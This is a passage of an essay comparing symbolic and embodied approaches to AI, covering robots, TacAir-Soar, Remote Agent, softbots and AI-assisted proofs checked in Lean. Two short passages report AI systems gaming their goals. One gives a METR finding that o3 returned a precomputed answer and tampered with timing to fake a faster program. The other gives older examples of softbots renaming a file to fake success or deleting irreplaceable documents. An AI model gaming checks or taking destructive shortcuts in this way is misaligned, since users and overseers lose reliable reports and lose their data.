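Most current robot-learning systems resemble Pengi more than Shakey in that they go quickly from an image to an action. But they learn their responses through training, whereas Agre and Chapman had to wire Pengi's by hand. People operate a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to predict their movements from the camera images and a written instruction. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model first writes out the next small task, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements. Like the three-layer robots, it separates choosing a task from carrying it out, although one network does both.

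Practice makes such systems more dependable. A system called RL-100 learned from demonstrations and then improved by trial and error. It completed all 1,000 of its test runs across eight tasks and ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing.

According to a 2026 article from MIT, robots trained on demonstrations often fail when a task differs from those they were shown or combines several steps. The article describes TiPToP, which, like Shakey, builds a model of the scene and plans its actions before it moves. *Embodied intelligence in 2026* (2026) adds that a program trained on one robot often does not work on a robot with a different shape.

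Other researchers train a network to predict the result of each action and use its predictions to plan. According to a Robohub post, these plans can be surprisingly fragile, especially when they are long. Tellex and Watkins (2026), in *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess*, emphasize another problem. A chess program receives the full position, but a robot has to act to get information. It may have to open a cupboard to find out whether there is a cup inside. Looking at the world is still essential, as Brooks said, but a robot needs some idea of what it does not know to decide where to look.

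In a September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records nothing they detect. This is a strong objection to training on video alone, but it doesn't apply to robots that also learn from touch or from their own practice. RL-100's eight tasks are too few to show that he is wrong about human-level dexterity.

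### Whether intelligence needs a body

Brooks discussed Alan Turing's views on embodied intelligence in 1991 and again in a recent post. In a 1948 report, Turing considered which skills a machine might learn without a body, and recommended games and code-breaking. He wrote that learning human languages seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible," though language models have since learned dozens of languages without either.

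Hubert Dreyfus held a stricter version of the view that intelligence requires a body. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that people need not search for what is relevant, because their bodily skills and needs make some things stand out. A hungry person notices food, and someone who can climb sees a way up a rock. Cameras and wheels would not be enough to give a machine this ability. In a 2007 paper, he criticized Brooks's robots for responding only to fixed features of their surroundings. He wrote that a machine might need a detailed model of a human body, with its desires and pleasures, to find things significant as people do.

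Language models are strong evidence against both versions as forecasts. They rely on the typed input and output that Brooks had ruled out, and they have no hunger or bodily skill. Yet they answer questions on almost any subject, and software agents built on them usually pick out what is relevant to a long task. Oren Etzioni had proposed software environments like the ones these agents work in as an alternative to robots in *Intelligence without Robots*, his reply to Brooks.

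One response is that these models are not really intelligent. A post from Stefanie Tellex's robotics laboratory at Brown University (2026) compares them to very sophisticated calculators for words and concludes that fluent language is not a sufficient test of intelligence. This is true in the sense that a language model cannot make tea, and by Newell and Simon's standard it lacks part of the range of human action. But if no performance in language, mathematics or programming would count as evidence of intelligence, the claim that intelligence requires a body is true only by definition.

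A better response is that language models learn from text written by people who have bodies. That text describes what it is like to lift, fall, eat and get tired, so the models did not have to discover these things. Their success therefore shows that an intelligent system does not need a body of its own, but not that intelligence could have developed in a world without bodies. The January 2026 preprint "Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment," which *Embodied intelligence in 2026* discusses, distinguishes being connected to the world from having a body. The distinction is useful because text, images and program output can all give a model information about the world even if it has no body.

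Brooks had expected reasoning to grow out of a robot's ability to move, but researchers can also give a body to a system that already reasons. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot to test whether abilities learned elsewhere would carry over. The models' controls ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.

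## Symbolic systems at work in rich environments

In the late 1980s, critics of symbolic AI argued that programs built on plans and models could not keep up with the real world. Its defenders had to choose which decisions to leave to fast reflexes and which to a slower reasoner, as anyone who lets a language model control a robot must do today. The hard case is a rich environment, one that changes on its own, is only partly visible, contains other agents and requires timely responses. In 1993 Vera and Simon answered the critics by describing symbolic programs that already worked in such environments. Larger trials followed, with simulated warplanes in 1997 and a real spacecraft in 1999.

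### What the situated-action theorists denied

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto, made the term "situated action" widely known with a 1987 book about people struggling with a photocopier. The copier had a help program that treated each thing a user did as a step in the plan its designers expected. When users were doing something else, it gave them instructions for the wrong job. Suchman concluded that plans are ways of talking about action before and after it happens, and that they do not control it. A canoeist may plan a course through rapids, she wrote, but in the rapids "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill.

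Vera and Simon replied that a canoeist who expects to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. They argued that most plans are strategies that make each action depend on what the person sees at the time. A good plan for the rapids includes ways of getting back on course after dodging a rock. This is a better account of plans than the one Suchman was attacking, which treated them as fixed lists of steps, but their reply makes her sound more extreme than she was. They admit in a footnote that she allowed, on the same page, that a plan can put the canoeist in a good starting position.

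Winograd and Flores argued that a programmer must list the alternatives in advance, but a manager in a real office has no such list. Vera and Simon answered that many symbolic programs revise their description of a problem as they work. Agre and Chapman said that Pengi, their game-playing program, did not use symbols in the traditional sense, because "the-bee-I-am-chasing" could refer to any bee. Vera and Simon compared it to "the largest disk not yet on the goal peg," a phrase they had used in an ordinary symbolic program.

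That program solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from peg A to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. A well-known method keeps a list of goals in memory and can announce every move without looking at the pegs, but it fails if someone else touches the disks. Vera and Simon's alternative has seven production rules and keeps no such list. With three disks, it starts like this:

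1. The largest disk not yet on C is the big one. The middle disk is in the way, so the goal becomes moving the middle disk to B.
2. The small disk is in the way of that move, so the goal becomes moving the small disk to C. Nothing prevents this, and the program does it.
3. The program looks at the pegs again and starts over with the largest disk not yet on C.

The program solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible. If someone moves a disk partway through, it carries on from the new position. Simon had also studied how people solve the puzzle. Beginners often react to what they see, as this program does, but with practice they tend to start planning moves for whole piles.

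The Tower of Hanoi example refutes the idea that a symbolic program must have a plan or an internal model. But the puzzle is not a rich environment, since all the disks are visible and none moves by itself.

### Phoenix and Navlab

Phoenix, a program by Paul Cohen and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts, fought simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Each bulldozer had two nearly independent parts. Its reflexes worked within seconds and moved it away from approaching flames. Its planner, which worked over hours, chose a plan from a library and arranged the steps on a timeline. Another program, the Fireboss, had the only map of the whole park but no sensors, so it relied on reports from the bulldozers, crews and aircraft.

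Suppose two bulldozers are due to meet on one side of the fire, but the wind changes and one retreats. The planning part does not detect this until its next routine check. It then works out new actions from the bulldozer's new position or chooses another plan. Cohen's team did not think reflexes alone could arrange such a meeting or divide equipment among several fires.

Critics could object that the fire was only a simulation. Vera and Simon compared this to saying that a pilot in a flight simulator is not really responding to a situation. The comparison works for time pressure, which a simulator can reproduce, but not for surprise, because nothing can happen in a simulated forest unless its programmers have allowed for it.

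Navlab, a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University, drove a half-mile route with three intersections through a suburban neighborhood at 8 to 10 miles per hour, and later exceeded 40 miles per hour on a public highway. It used a camera, a laser range finder and motion sensors to track its position on an internal map. A navigator program used the map to plan the route, and an obstacle detector could override everything else.

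In one version of Navlab, a neural network called ALVINN steered the van. Its builder, Dean Pomerleau, had a person drive while the network received a coarse video image of the road, and he adjusted the weights until its output matched the driver's steering. Good drivers rarely leave their lane, so the network would not have learned how to get back into it. Pomerleau therefore shifted the images to show the road as it would look from a van that had strayed, and calculated the right steering correction for each.

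ALVINN could follow a road but had no representation of a destination. It also could not detect, after a turn from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road, that a network trained on two-lane roads should take over. When the van had to choose a direction, a program called the arbitrator transferred control from the network to the navigator. Pomerleau and his colleagues Jay Gowdy and Charles Thorpe wrote in 1991 that the networks needed a source of symbolic knowledge to complete a trip. Navlab is therefore good evidence that symbols are useful for navigation, but its steering was a skill that nobody had written down as rules.

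Thorpe's group had earlier built indoor robots similar to Brooks's, and they failed badly outdoors. Vera and Simon used this failure to question whether Brooks's methods would extend to other environments. The same question applies to Phoenix, which had worked only in its simulated park.

### A thousand hours of rules: TacAir-Soar

TacAir-Soar flew simulated military aircraft. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began building it in 1992 using Soar, a general rule-based system that Newell had developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Some of Soar's production rules propose actions and others choose among them. If an action is too large to carry out directly, Soar makes it a goal and looks for smaller actions that would achieve it. Intercepting an enemy aircraft might require attacking it with a missile, which requires getting within range,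 which requires turning left. If the enemy flees, the rules behind the smaller actions no longer match, so Soar drops those actions but keeps the mission.

By 1999 TacAir-Soar had about 5,200 rules and could fly most of the missions that American military airplanes fly. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes the program's largest trial, a 48-hour training exercise in 1997 in which it flew all the American airplanes. The organizers assigned it 722 sorties, or individual flights, and it flew more than 95 percent of them. Even at an hour and a half each, that is over a thousand hours of simulated flying. The percentage of sorties flown measures whether the program could keep going for two days without constant help, not how well it fought.

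*Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes two 1998 events at an Air Force laboratory in Arizona. In the first, TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties over five days alongside human pilots in simulators. For the first two days it shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. This was partly a bad sign, because the trainees were failing to protect it and it was fighting instead of bombing its targets. By the end of the week the trainees had improved, and TacAir-Soar nearly always reached its targets.

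One trainee lost his flight leader and followed a TacAir-Soar aircraft for some distance before a controller corrected him. Nielsen and colleagues took this as evidence that the program flew like a person. The evidence is weak because the trainee was confused and saw only the outside of an airplane, and Nielsen worked for the company developing the software. Observers at close range also noticed jerky corrections in the program's flying.

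In the second event, pilots gave a TacAir-Soar wingman spoken orders through speech-recognition software. A new pilot needed only about five minutes to learn the vocabulary, but the program could not process orders outside it. One pilot worded his orders loosely, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn to a new heading, it kept its course and asked him for an authentication code, as the rules required for an order it did not recognize. Military aviation suits this kind of program unusually well because pilots already use standard phrases and written procedures.

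### Remote Agent and the spacecraft

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft on its way to an asteroid. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for a given period, and worked out the commands itself. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the program's main parts: a planner that scheduled the activities, an executive that carried them out, and a program called Livingstone that diagnosed faults.

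Livingstone had a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails in various ways. It compared the readings it received with the model's predictions. If they disagreed, it searched for the most likely combination of failures that would explain the readings. When it ruled out one combination, it used the reason to rule out others, much as modern satisfiability solvers do.

The failures in the experiment were simulated, but Remote Agent could not distinguish them from real ones. The descriptions below come from Nayak and colleagues and from *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a statement by JPL, which ran the mission.

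| Simulated failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The camera's power switch is stuck on | Makes a new plan that leaves the camera on |
| A sensor gives a false reading | Identifies the sensor as faulty, not the device it monitors |
| A thruster is stuck off | Switches to another set of thrusters |

The experiment began on Monday, May 17. By Tuesday morning Remote Agent had failed to turn off the engine on schedule because two parts of the executive had stopped, each waiting for a signal from the other. This had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. Engineers ended the test with about 70 percent of its objectives complete, then designed and tested a six-hour version overnight. They had also written a repair, but the mission's managers thought it needed more testing and did not send it. On Friday the unrepaired program met the remaining objectives, even though a fault in supporting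 software gave it incorrect information about the engine's state.

The deadlock was an ordinary programming error and had little to do with symbolic reasoning. Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive in 1997, using a program that systematically checks the possible orders of events.

The planner's problems are more relevant to the old objections. Its testers had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but some turns took more than an hour. A shorter mission also left less spare time between activities. As a result, the planner had to undo earlier choices more often and sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan, which was a small-scale case of combinatorial explosion. Nayak and colleagues designed the final two-day mission to avoid the difficult combinations, but they estimated from 88 more tests that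 the planner would still fail at about 0.5 percent of possible starting times.

Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for only a few days, and controllers could switch it off with one command. But it used at most 45 percent of a 20-megahertz processor and handled problems that its builders had not expected. Starting in 2003, another symbolic planner chose and rescheduled observations on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite for more than a decade. These missions make it hard to maintain that symbolic planning cannot work outside a toy world.

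### Knowledge for one job

Experts had to supply the knowledge for each of these systems, so the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck that had slowed expert systems remained. TacAir-Soar's builders linked its rules to the military documents and interviews they came from, which made the rules easier to check but also shows how much the builders had to write. Its 5,200 rules about flying would not have helped it fight a forest fire. Remote Agent's general programs could work on another spacecraft, but engineers would have to describe the new hardware and its constraints.

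Testing added to the work. The Remote Agent team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months, and on one of the most realistic test computers they could run only ten tests in four weeks. That much testing is manageable for a spacecraft with a short list of parts, but a household robot would meet far more combinations of objects and events.

In the simulations, some programs also did not need perception. TacAir-Soar received the positions of detected aircraft as data, so it never had to find an airplane in a picture. Navlab had to interpret camera images, and a trained network did this very successfully.

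These trials therefore rebut the claim that symbol systems are too slow or rigid for a changing world. They support the sufficiency claim only slightly, because each system did one job. They do not overcome the objections to the engineering claim, because nobody had shown how to write down the knowledge needed for all the jobs a person can do.

### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

As a second defense, Vera and Simon argued that their opponents' systems were symbolic too. They defined a symbol as a pattern that denotes something and that a system can compare with other patterns. By this definition, they counted the information in DNA as symbolic and said that a neuron's activation could be a symbol. Brooks's first robot, Allen, added up pushes from sonar echoes, and they called such robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems." In a footnote, they wrote that they believed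 Navlab's neural network was symbolic too, but they did not argue for it.

Pomerleau, who had built that network, disagreed. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) complained that Vera and Simon were forcing ALVINN into "their already bulging symbolist tent" and had stretched the hypothesis too far. If every signal in a machine is a symbol, the hypothesis implies little more than that a computer can be intelligent. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* quotes their remark that only "a dualist or some other sort of mystic" would then deny that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. The claim that they are necessary becomes almost as empty, because any machine that responds to its surroundings contains signals.

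Touretzky and Pomerleau were right about this. Vera and Simon's definition also conflicts with their conclusion, where they require a symbol system to build complex structures out of patterns, store them in memory and modify them. Pengi's central circuit had no memory of its own, so although it may have used symbols in a loose sense, it did not do what Vera and Simon said makes a system intelligent.

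Newell and Simon's defenders could have accepted that ALVINN steered without symbols, because the 1976 hypothesis is about general intelligence and ALVINN could only steer. They could still have held that anything with the full range of human abilities must use symbols. Researchers can test that claim if symbols are defined more narrowly, as things the system must be able to copy, compare and combine. McCoy and colleagues began to do this with language models.

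Other replies concerned what kind of thing a mental symbol is. William Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation*, accused symbolic theorists of a category error, because they treated brain processes as similar in kind to the symbols people write and read. Newell had invited this criticism by explaining the hypothesis with the examples of people using books and using a fish as a symbol for Christianity, in a passage Slezak (1994) quotes in *Situated Cognition*. A fish on a wall means something only to people who know the convention, and there is no such reader for a pattern in the brain. Vera and Simon could answer that designation, as Newell and Simon had defined it, needs no reader. That answer avoids the category error but does not solve Harnad's grounding problem.

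James Greeno, a psychologist who studied learning, had described a dieter who needs three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. The dieter measures out half a cup, spreads it into a circle and cuts away a quarter, without multiplying the fractions. Greeno concluded that people use resources in the situation rather than symbolic computation. Slezak agreed with Vera and Simon that this does not follow, just as a carpenter's inattention to the hammer does not show that the brain does not represent it.

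But Slezak also thought that Vera and Simon had missed the point when they told their critics to "get out of the armchair" and do experiments, because no experiment could settle what should count as a symbol. He was right that the two sides had to agree on this first, though experiments could then have settled plenty of other questions.

### Software as an environment

In *Intelligence without Robots*, his 1993 reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that the agents had to be robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, since people depend on it and researchers did not design it to test AI. Experiments there are cheap, and researchers can avoid problems with cameras and motors that Etzioni considered difficult but peripheral. He proposed software as a complement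 to robotics and called his agents softbots, for "software robots."

His group's softbot worked in UNIX, an operating system that people control with typed commands. Its planner described each command much as Shakey's planner, STRIPS, described actions. But the softbot had to plan with incomplete information, because no program could hold a description of every file on a network and other users were changing things all the time.

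Suppose a user wants to print a file on an idle printer. The softbot does not know which printers are idle, so it cannot plan every step in advance. It has to plan a command that checks a printer's queue, run it, and use the result to choose the next step. The softbot therefore alternates between planning and acting, and it takes some actions only to get information.

The softbot also needed a way to determine when to stop looking. This had been easy for SHRDLU, which had a complete record of its blocks. In 1994 Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld enabled the softbot to treat its information about particular parts of its environment as complete. After listing all the files in one folder, it could conclude that the folder contained no others, without drawing any conclusion about the rest of the network.

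Planners could also satisfy a goal in ways the user did not intend. A simple planner that has to find a file named "budget" could rename another file "budget" and report success. Etzioni and his colleagues therefore made their planning language distinguish between finding out whether something is true and making it true. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni described a more worrying example, in which a softbot frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable documents, and proposed giving softbots explicit restrictions on what they may disturb.

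Today's computer-using agents confirm Etzioni's main claim. OSWorld, a 2024 test by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, has 369 tasks in real programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. People completed about 72 percent of them, and the best AI model at first completed 12 percent. By September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61 percent on an updated version, and the agents of late 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Like the softbot, these agents search for missing information, act, check the result and change their approach, and they developed these abilities without robot bodies. Software is also as convenient as Etzioni expected, because researchers can run thousands of copies of a test environment at once.

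Etzioni's expectations about method have held up less well. He thought softbots would let researchers concentrate on classical AI problems such as planning, and his group wrote descriptions of UNIX commands by hand. Language models instead learned about commands from manuals, programs and online discussions, and improved through practice. Most of them have no separate planner of the kind he was studying. Perception also turned out to matter, since many agents work from screenshots and must find the right button before clicking it.

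Brooks could still object that software is an unusually easy world for a symbol system, because people have already divided it into named files, folders and commands, whereas the objects in a kitchen are not labeled. Success on a computer is therefore little evidence that an agent could make tea, but it is evidence about general reasoning, because the jobs people do on computers range from accounting to scientific research.

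The softbot's problem of stating goals persists with language models. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, had instead returned an answer the grading software had already computed, and had also interfered with the timing. Etzioni's group could use their planning language to specify the difference between finding a file and renaming one, but a language model has to learn such distinctions from its training.

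## Neural networks joined to proof checkers and planners

OpenAI's o3 could fake a faster program because the grading software could not detect the trick. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step of an argument against fixed rules, which makes it much harder to fool. Several of the strongest mathematical AI systems since 2024 have combined a neural network with such a symbolic program. Supporters of symbolic AI count these hybrid systems as evidence for their side. Whether they are right depends on what the symbolic part does in each system and whether the network could have solved the same problems without it.

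### A one-line theorem in Lean

Proof assistants are about as old as Shakey. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, dates Automath, an early one, to 1967. According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, the most popular among mathematicians today is Lean, and his main reason for using it is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. A complete theorem in Lean can fit on one line:

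```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` states that if h is a proof of "p and q," then "q and p" is also true. The rest is the proof. `h.1` is the half of h that proves p, `h.2` is the half that proves q, and the angle brackets combine them in the new order. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program that applies the rules of Lean's logic, compares each piece with what the statement requires. If someone writes `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, the kernel rejects the line because the first place needs a proof of q.

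The kernel works only on the form of the symbols, so it treats this line the same way whatever p and q mean. It does nothing to find the proof. The General Problem Solver had a similar rule for swapping the sides of an "and," but the program had to determine when to use the rule.

Lean can accept a badly worded statement, as Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London shows in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. His example is two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as meaningful and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

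### Learning from the checker's verdicts

For longer proofs, people usually give Lean a series of commands, or tactics, and after each one Lean displays what is still left to prove. A neural network can learn from this. With the theorem above, the loop might go like this:

1. Lean displays the goal "q and p" and the assumption h.
2. The network proposes splitting the goal. Lean accepts the step and displays two smaller goals, q and p.
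3. For q, the network proposes `h.1`. Lean rejects it.
4. The network proposes `h.2` for q and `h.1` for p. Lean accepts both, and no goals remain.
5. Training adjusts the network's weights to make successful steps more likely in similar positions.

A real proof may need hundreds of steps, each with thousands of library theorems to choose from, so the danger of combinatorial explosion is as great as it was in 1956. The neural network reduces the search as a heuristic would, but no one has to write the heuristic or grade the network's practice attempts.

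Loops like this one now produce research results. The Brief (2026) summarizes a May 2026 paper about an agent in which a language model proposes proofs and Lean checks each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem.

### AlphaGeometry

In AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in January 2024, a symbolic engine finds most of the proof, and the neural network helps only when the engine gets stuck.

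In a triangle ABC, the sides AB and AC are equally long, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first applies its rules to everything it has. If none of them leads to the goal, the network suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they have the same shape, and the angles at B and C are equal. The deduction is easy once D is added, but one could add infinitely many points, and the engine's rules do not indicate which would help.

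The network learned to suggest points without seeing any human proofs. Trinh's team generated random figures and had the engine deduce whatever it could about each one. They traced each conclusion back through the steps that led to it. If the proof used a point that did not appear in the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful addition. They collected about 100 million proofs this way, and nine million of them used added points.

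They tested the system on 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for secondary-school students.

| Solver | Problems solved (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Geometric deduction rules alone | 7 |
| The same, with algebra for angles, ratios and distances | 14 |
| The same, with hand-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medalist | 25.9 |

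Learned suggestions therefore did better than hand-written ones, which counts against the engineering claim. But later in 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues showed that symbolic methods could do better than they had so far. They combined deduction and algebra with a method that the mathematician Wu Wenjun had developed in the 1970s, which turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. The combination solved 21 of the 30 problems without a neural network, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed. It ran on a laptop and took five minutes or less per problem.

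### From AlphaProof to ordinary language

Geometry suits a specialized engine, but most olympiad problems are about numbers, algebra or counting. For these DeepMind built AlphaProof, which learns from whether Lean accepts its proofs, in a loop like the one above, and searches for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves. A chess program can generate its own practice games, but AlphaProof needed a supply of problems, so a language model translated about a million of them from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because it tried to disprove each statement as well as prove it. For especially hard problems, it generated many variations, practiced on those and then returned to the original.

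At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved completely. An improved AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand beforehand. The systems took up to three days to solve some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

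A year later Google and OpenAI each gave a general language model that year's problems from the same contest. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limits, and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Neither model used a proof assistant during the test, but systems that did use one reached a similar level. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems, with proofs that Lean had checked.

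By the summer of 2025, a network could write difficult proofs without a symbolic system, which its designers had found essential a year earlier. This weakens the claim that exact reasoning requires a separate component with built-in rules. The networks may still have formed something like symbols internally, as one open language model appears to have done for simpler tasks.

### Three results of 2026

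Olympiad problems have known solutions, but in 2026 AI systems went on to settle famous open questions. The role of symbolic software in these results varied widely.

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives *n* times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recounts that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements with n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Even this small power of *n* eventually outgrows the grid's factor, so the conjecture is false. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it themselves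 and wrote a 19-page companion. Establishing the result did not require a proof assistant, though it is less clear what software the model may have used while working.

The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian measures how such a map stretches space around each point. Where the Jacobian is not zero, nearby inputs all have different outputs, so the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone everywhere.

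Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X, in a post that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls very casual. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the language model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The map takes three numbers to three others, and its Jacobian is −2 everywhere. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't always be recovered from the output. For example, the third of the map's formulas, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, equals 0 at the first input and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second.

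Anyone with some patience can do the rest by hand, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* showed that a few lines of algebra software are enough too. Formal verification was therefore reassuring but hardly necessary. Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

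The hard part was finding the map, and in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao worked out why brute force would probably have failed. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the Jacobian have to be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He then explained the example with a simpler operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs have the same output. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root came from which polynomial. The multiplication can therefore be reversed locally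 but not globally. The example must then be cut down to three dimensions, and Tao admitted that he had no fully satisfying geometric reason why that succeeds.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis required symbolic software far more. It is the claim that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly one half. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. He wanted to adapt an argument that settles a similar question in a simpler setting, but that argument uses repeated zeros, which have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating them with an extremely long chain of a construction from another part of number theory, in which Alpöge was not an expert. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he had not yet mastered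 it all, so he published only the Lean code.

No referee could have read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the 17 million lines of code after about a day, on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
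- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks as they ran. The code had 175,187 files. One independent checker verified the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. Lean was indispensable for establishing that the proof was correct, while the main ideas came from exchanges between Alpöge and a language model.

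### What a checked proof leaves open

A checker guarantees that the conclusion follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes two lines to state in Mathlib, but it can be much harder. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary.

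The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but reading the statement it proves requires going through about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of them. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made it false. This is a small example of Harnad's grounding problem, because the kernel connects symbols only to other symbols, and a person has to connect them to the groups that mathematicians have in mind.

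The checkers are programs too, and Lean's kernel had a bug in 2026 that affected its reliability, so the Riemann proof also went through two checkers whose own soundness has been formally proved. By November, three of OpenAI's 722 papers had been retracted because of a sign error, but none of the three had Lean code.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, 17 million lines of code are not a proof. Their complaint matters to mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true, but it does not cast doubt on the result. The lack of insight may also be temporary. Mathematicians had a geometric explanation of the Jacobian counterexample within days. The Riemann argument is far longer, but Alpöge expects people to simplify it a great deal.

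### Language models against classical planners

Planning offers a cleaner comparison because a symbolic program and a language model can attempt the same problems. Classical planners descend from Shakey's STRIPS and guide their search with heuristics calculated from the problem itself.

Early language models were very poor at planning. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University gave them 600 small problems about stacking blocks, and GPT-4 solved about 35 percent. The researchers then changed the names in the problems, so that picking up a block became "attack" and being on top of another block became "craves." The logic was the same, but GPT-4 now solved almost none. It had apparently relied on what it had read about blocks. The change makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the form of the symbols. One such planner, Fast Downward,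 solved every problem in about a quarter of a second on average.

Models that reason at length before answering did better. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. It still did badly on block problems that needed 20 or more steps.

In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp set a much harder test of 360 problems from eight subjects, taken from a recent planning competition. They compared language models with LAMA, a strong classical planner. The models had to write a full plan without running any programs, and a separate program checked it.

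| | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 205 of 360 (57%) | 152 of 360 (42%) |
| LAMA | 204 of 360 (57%) | 204 of 360 (57%) |

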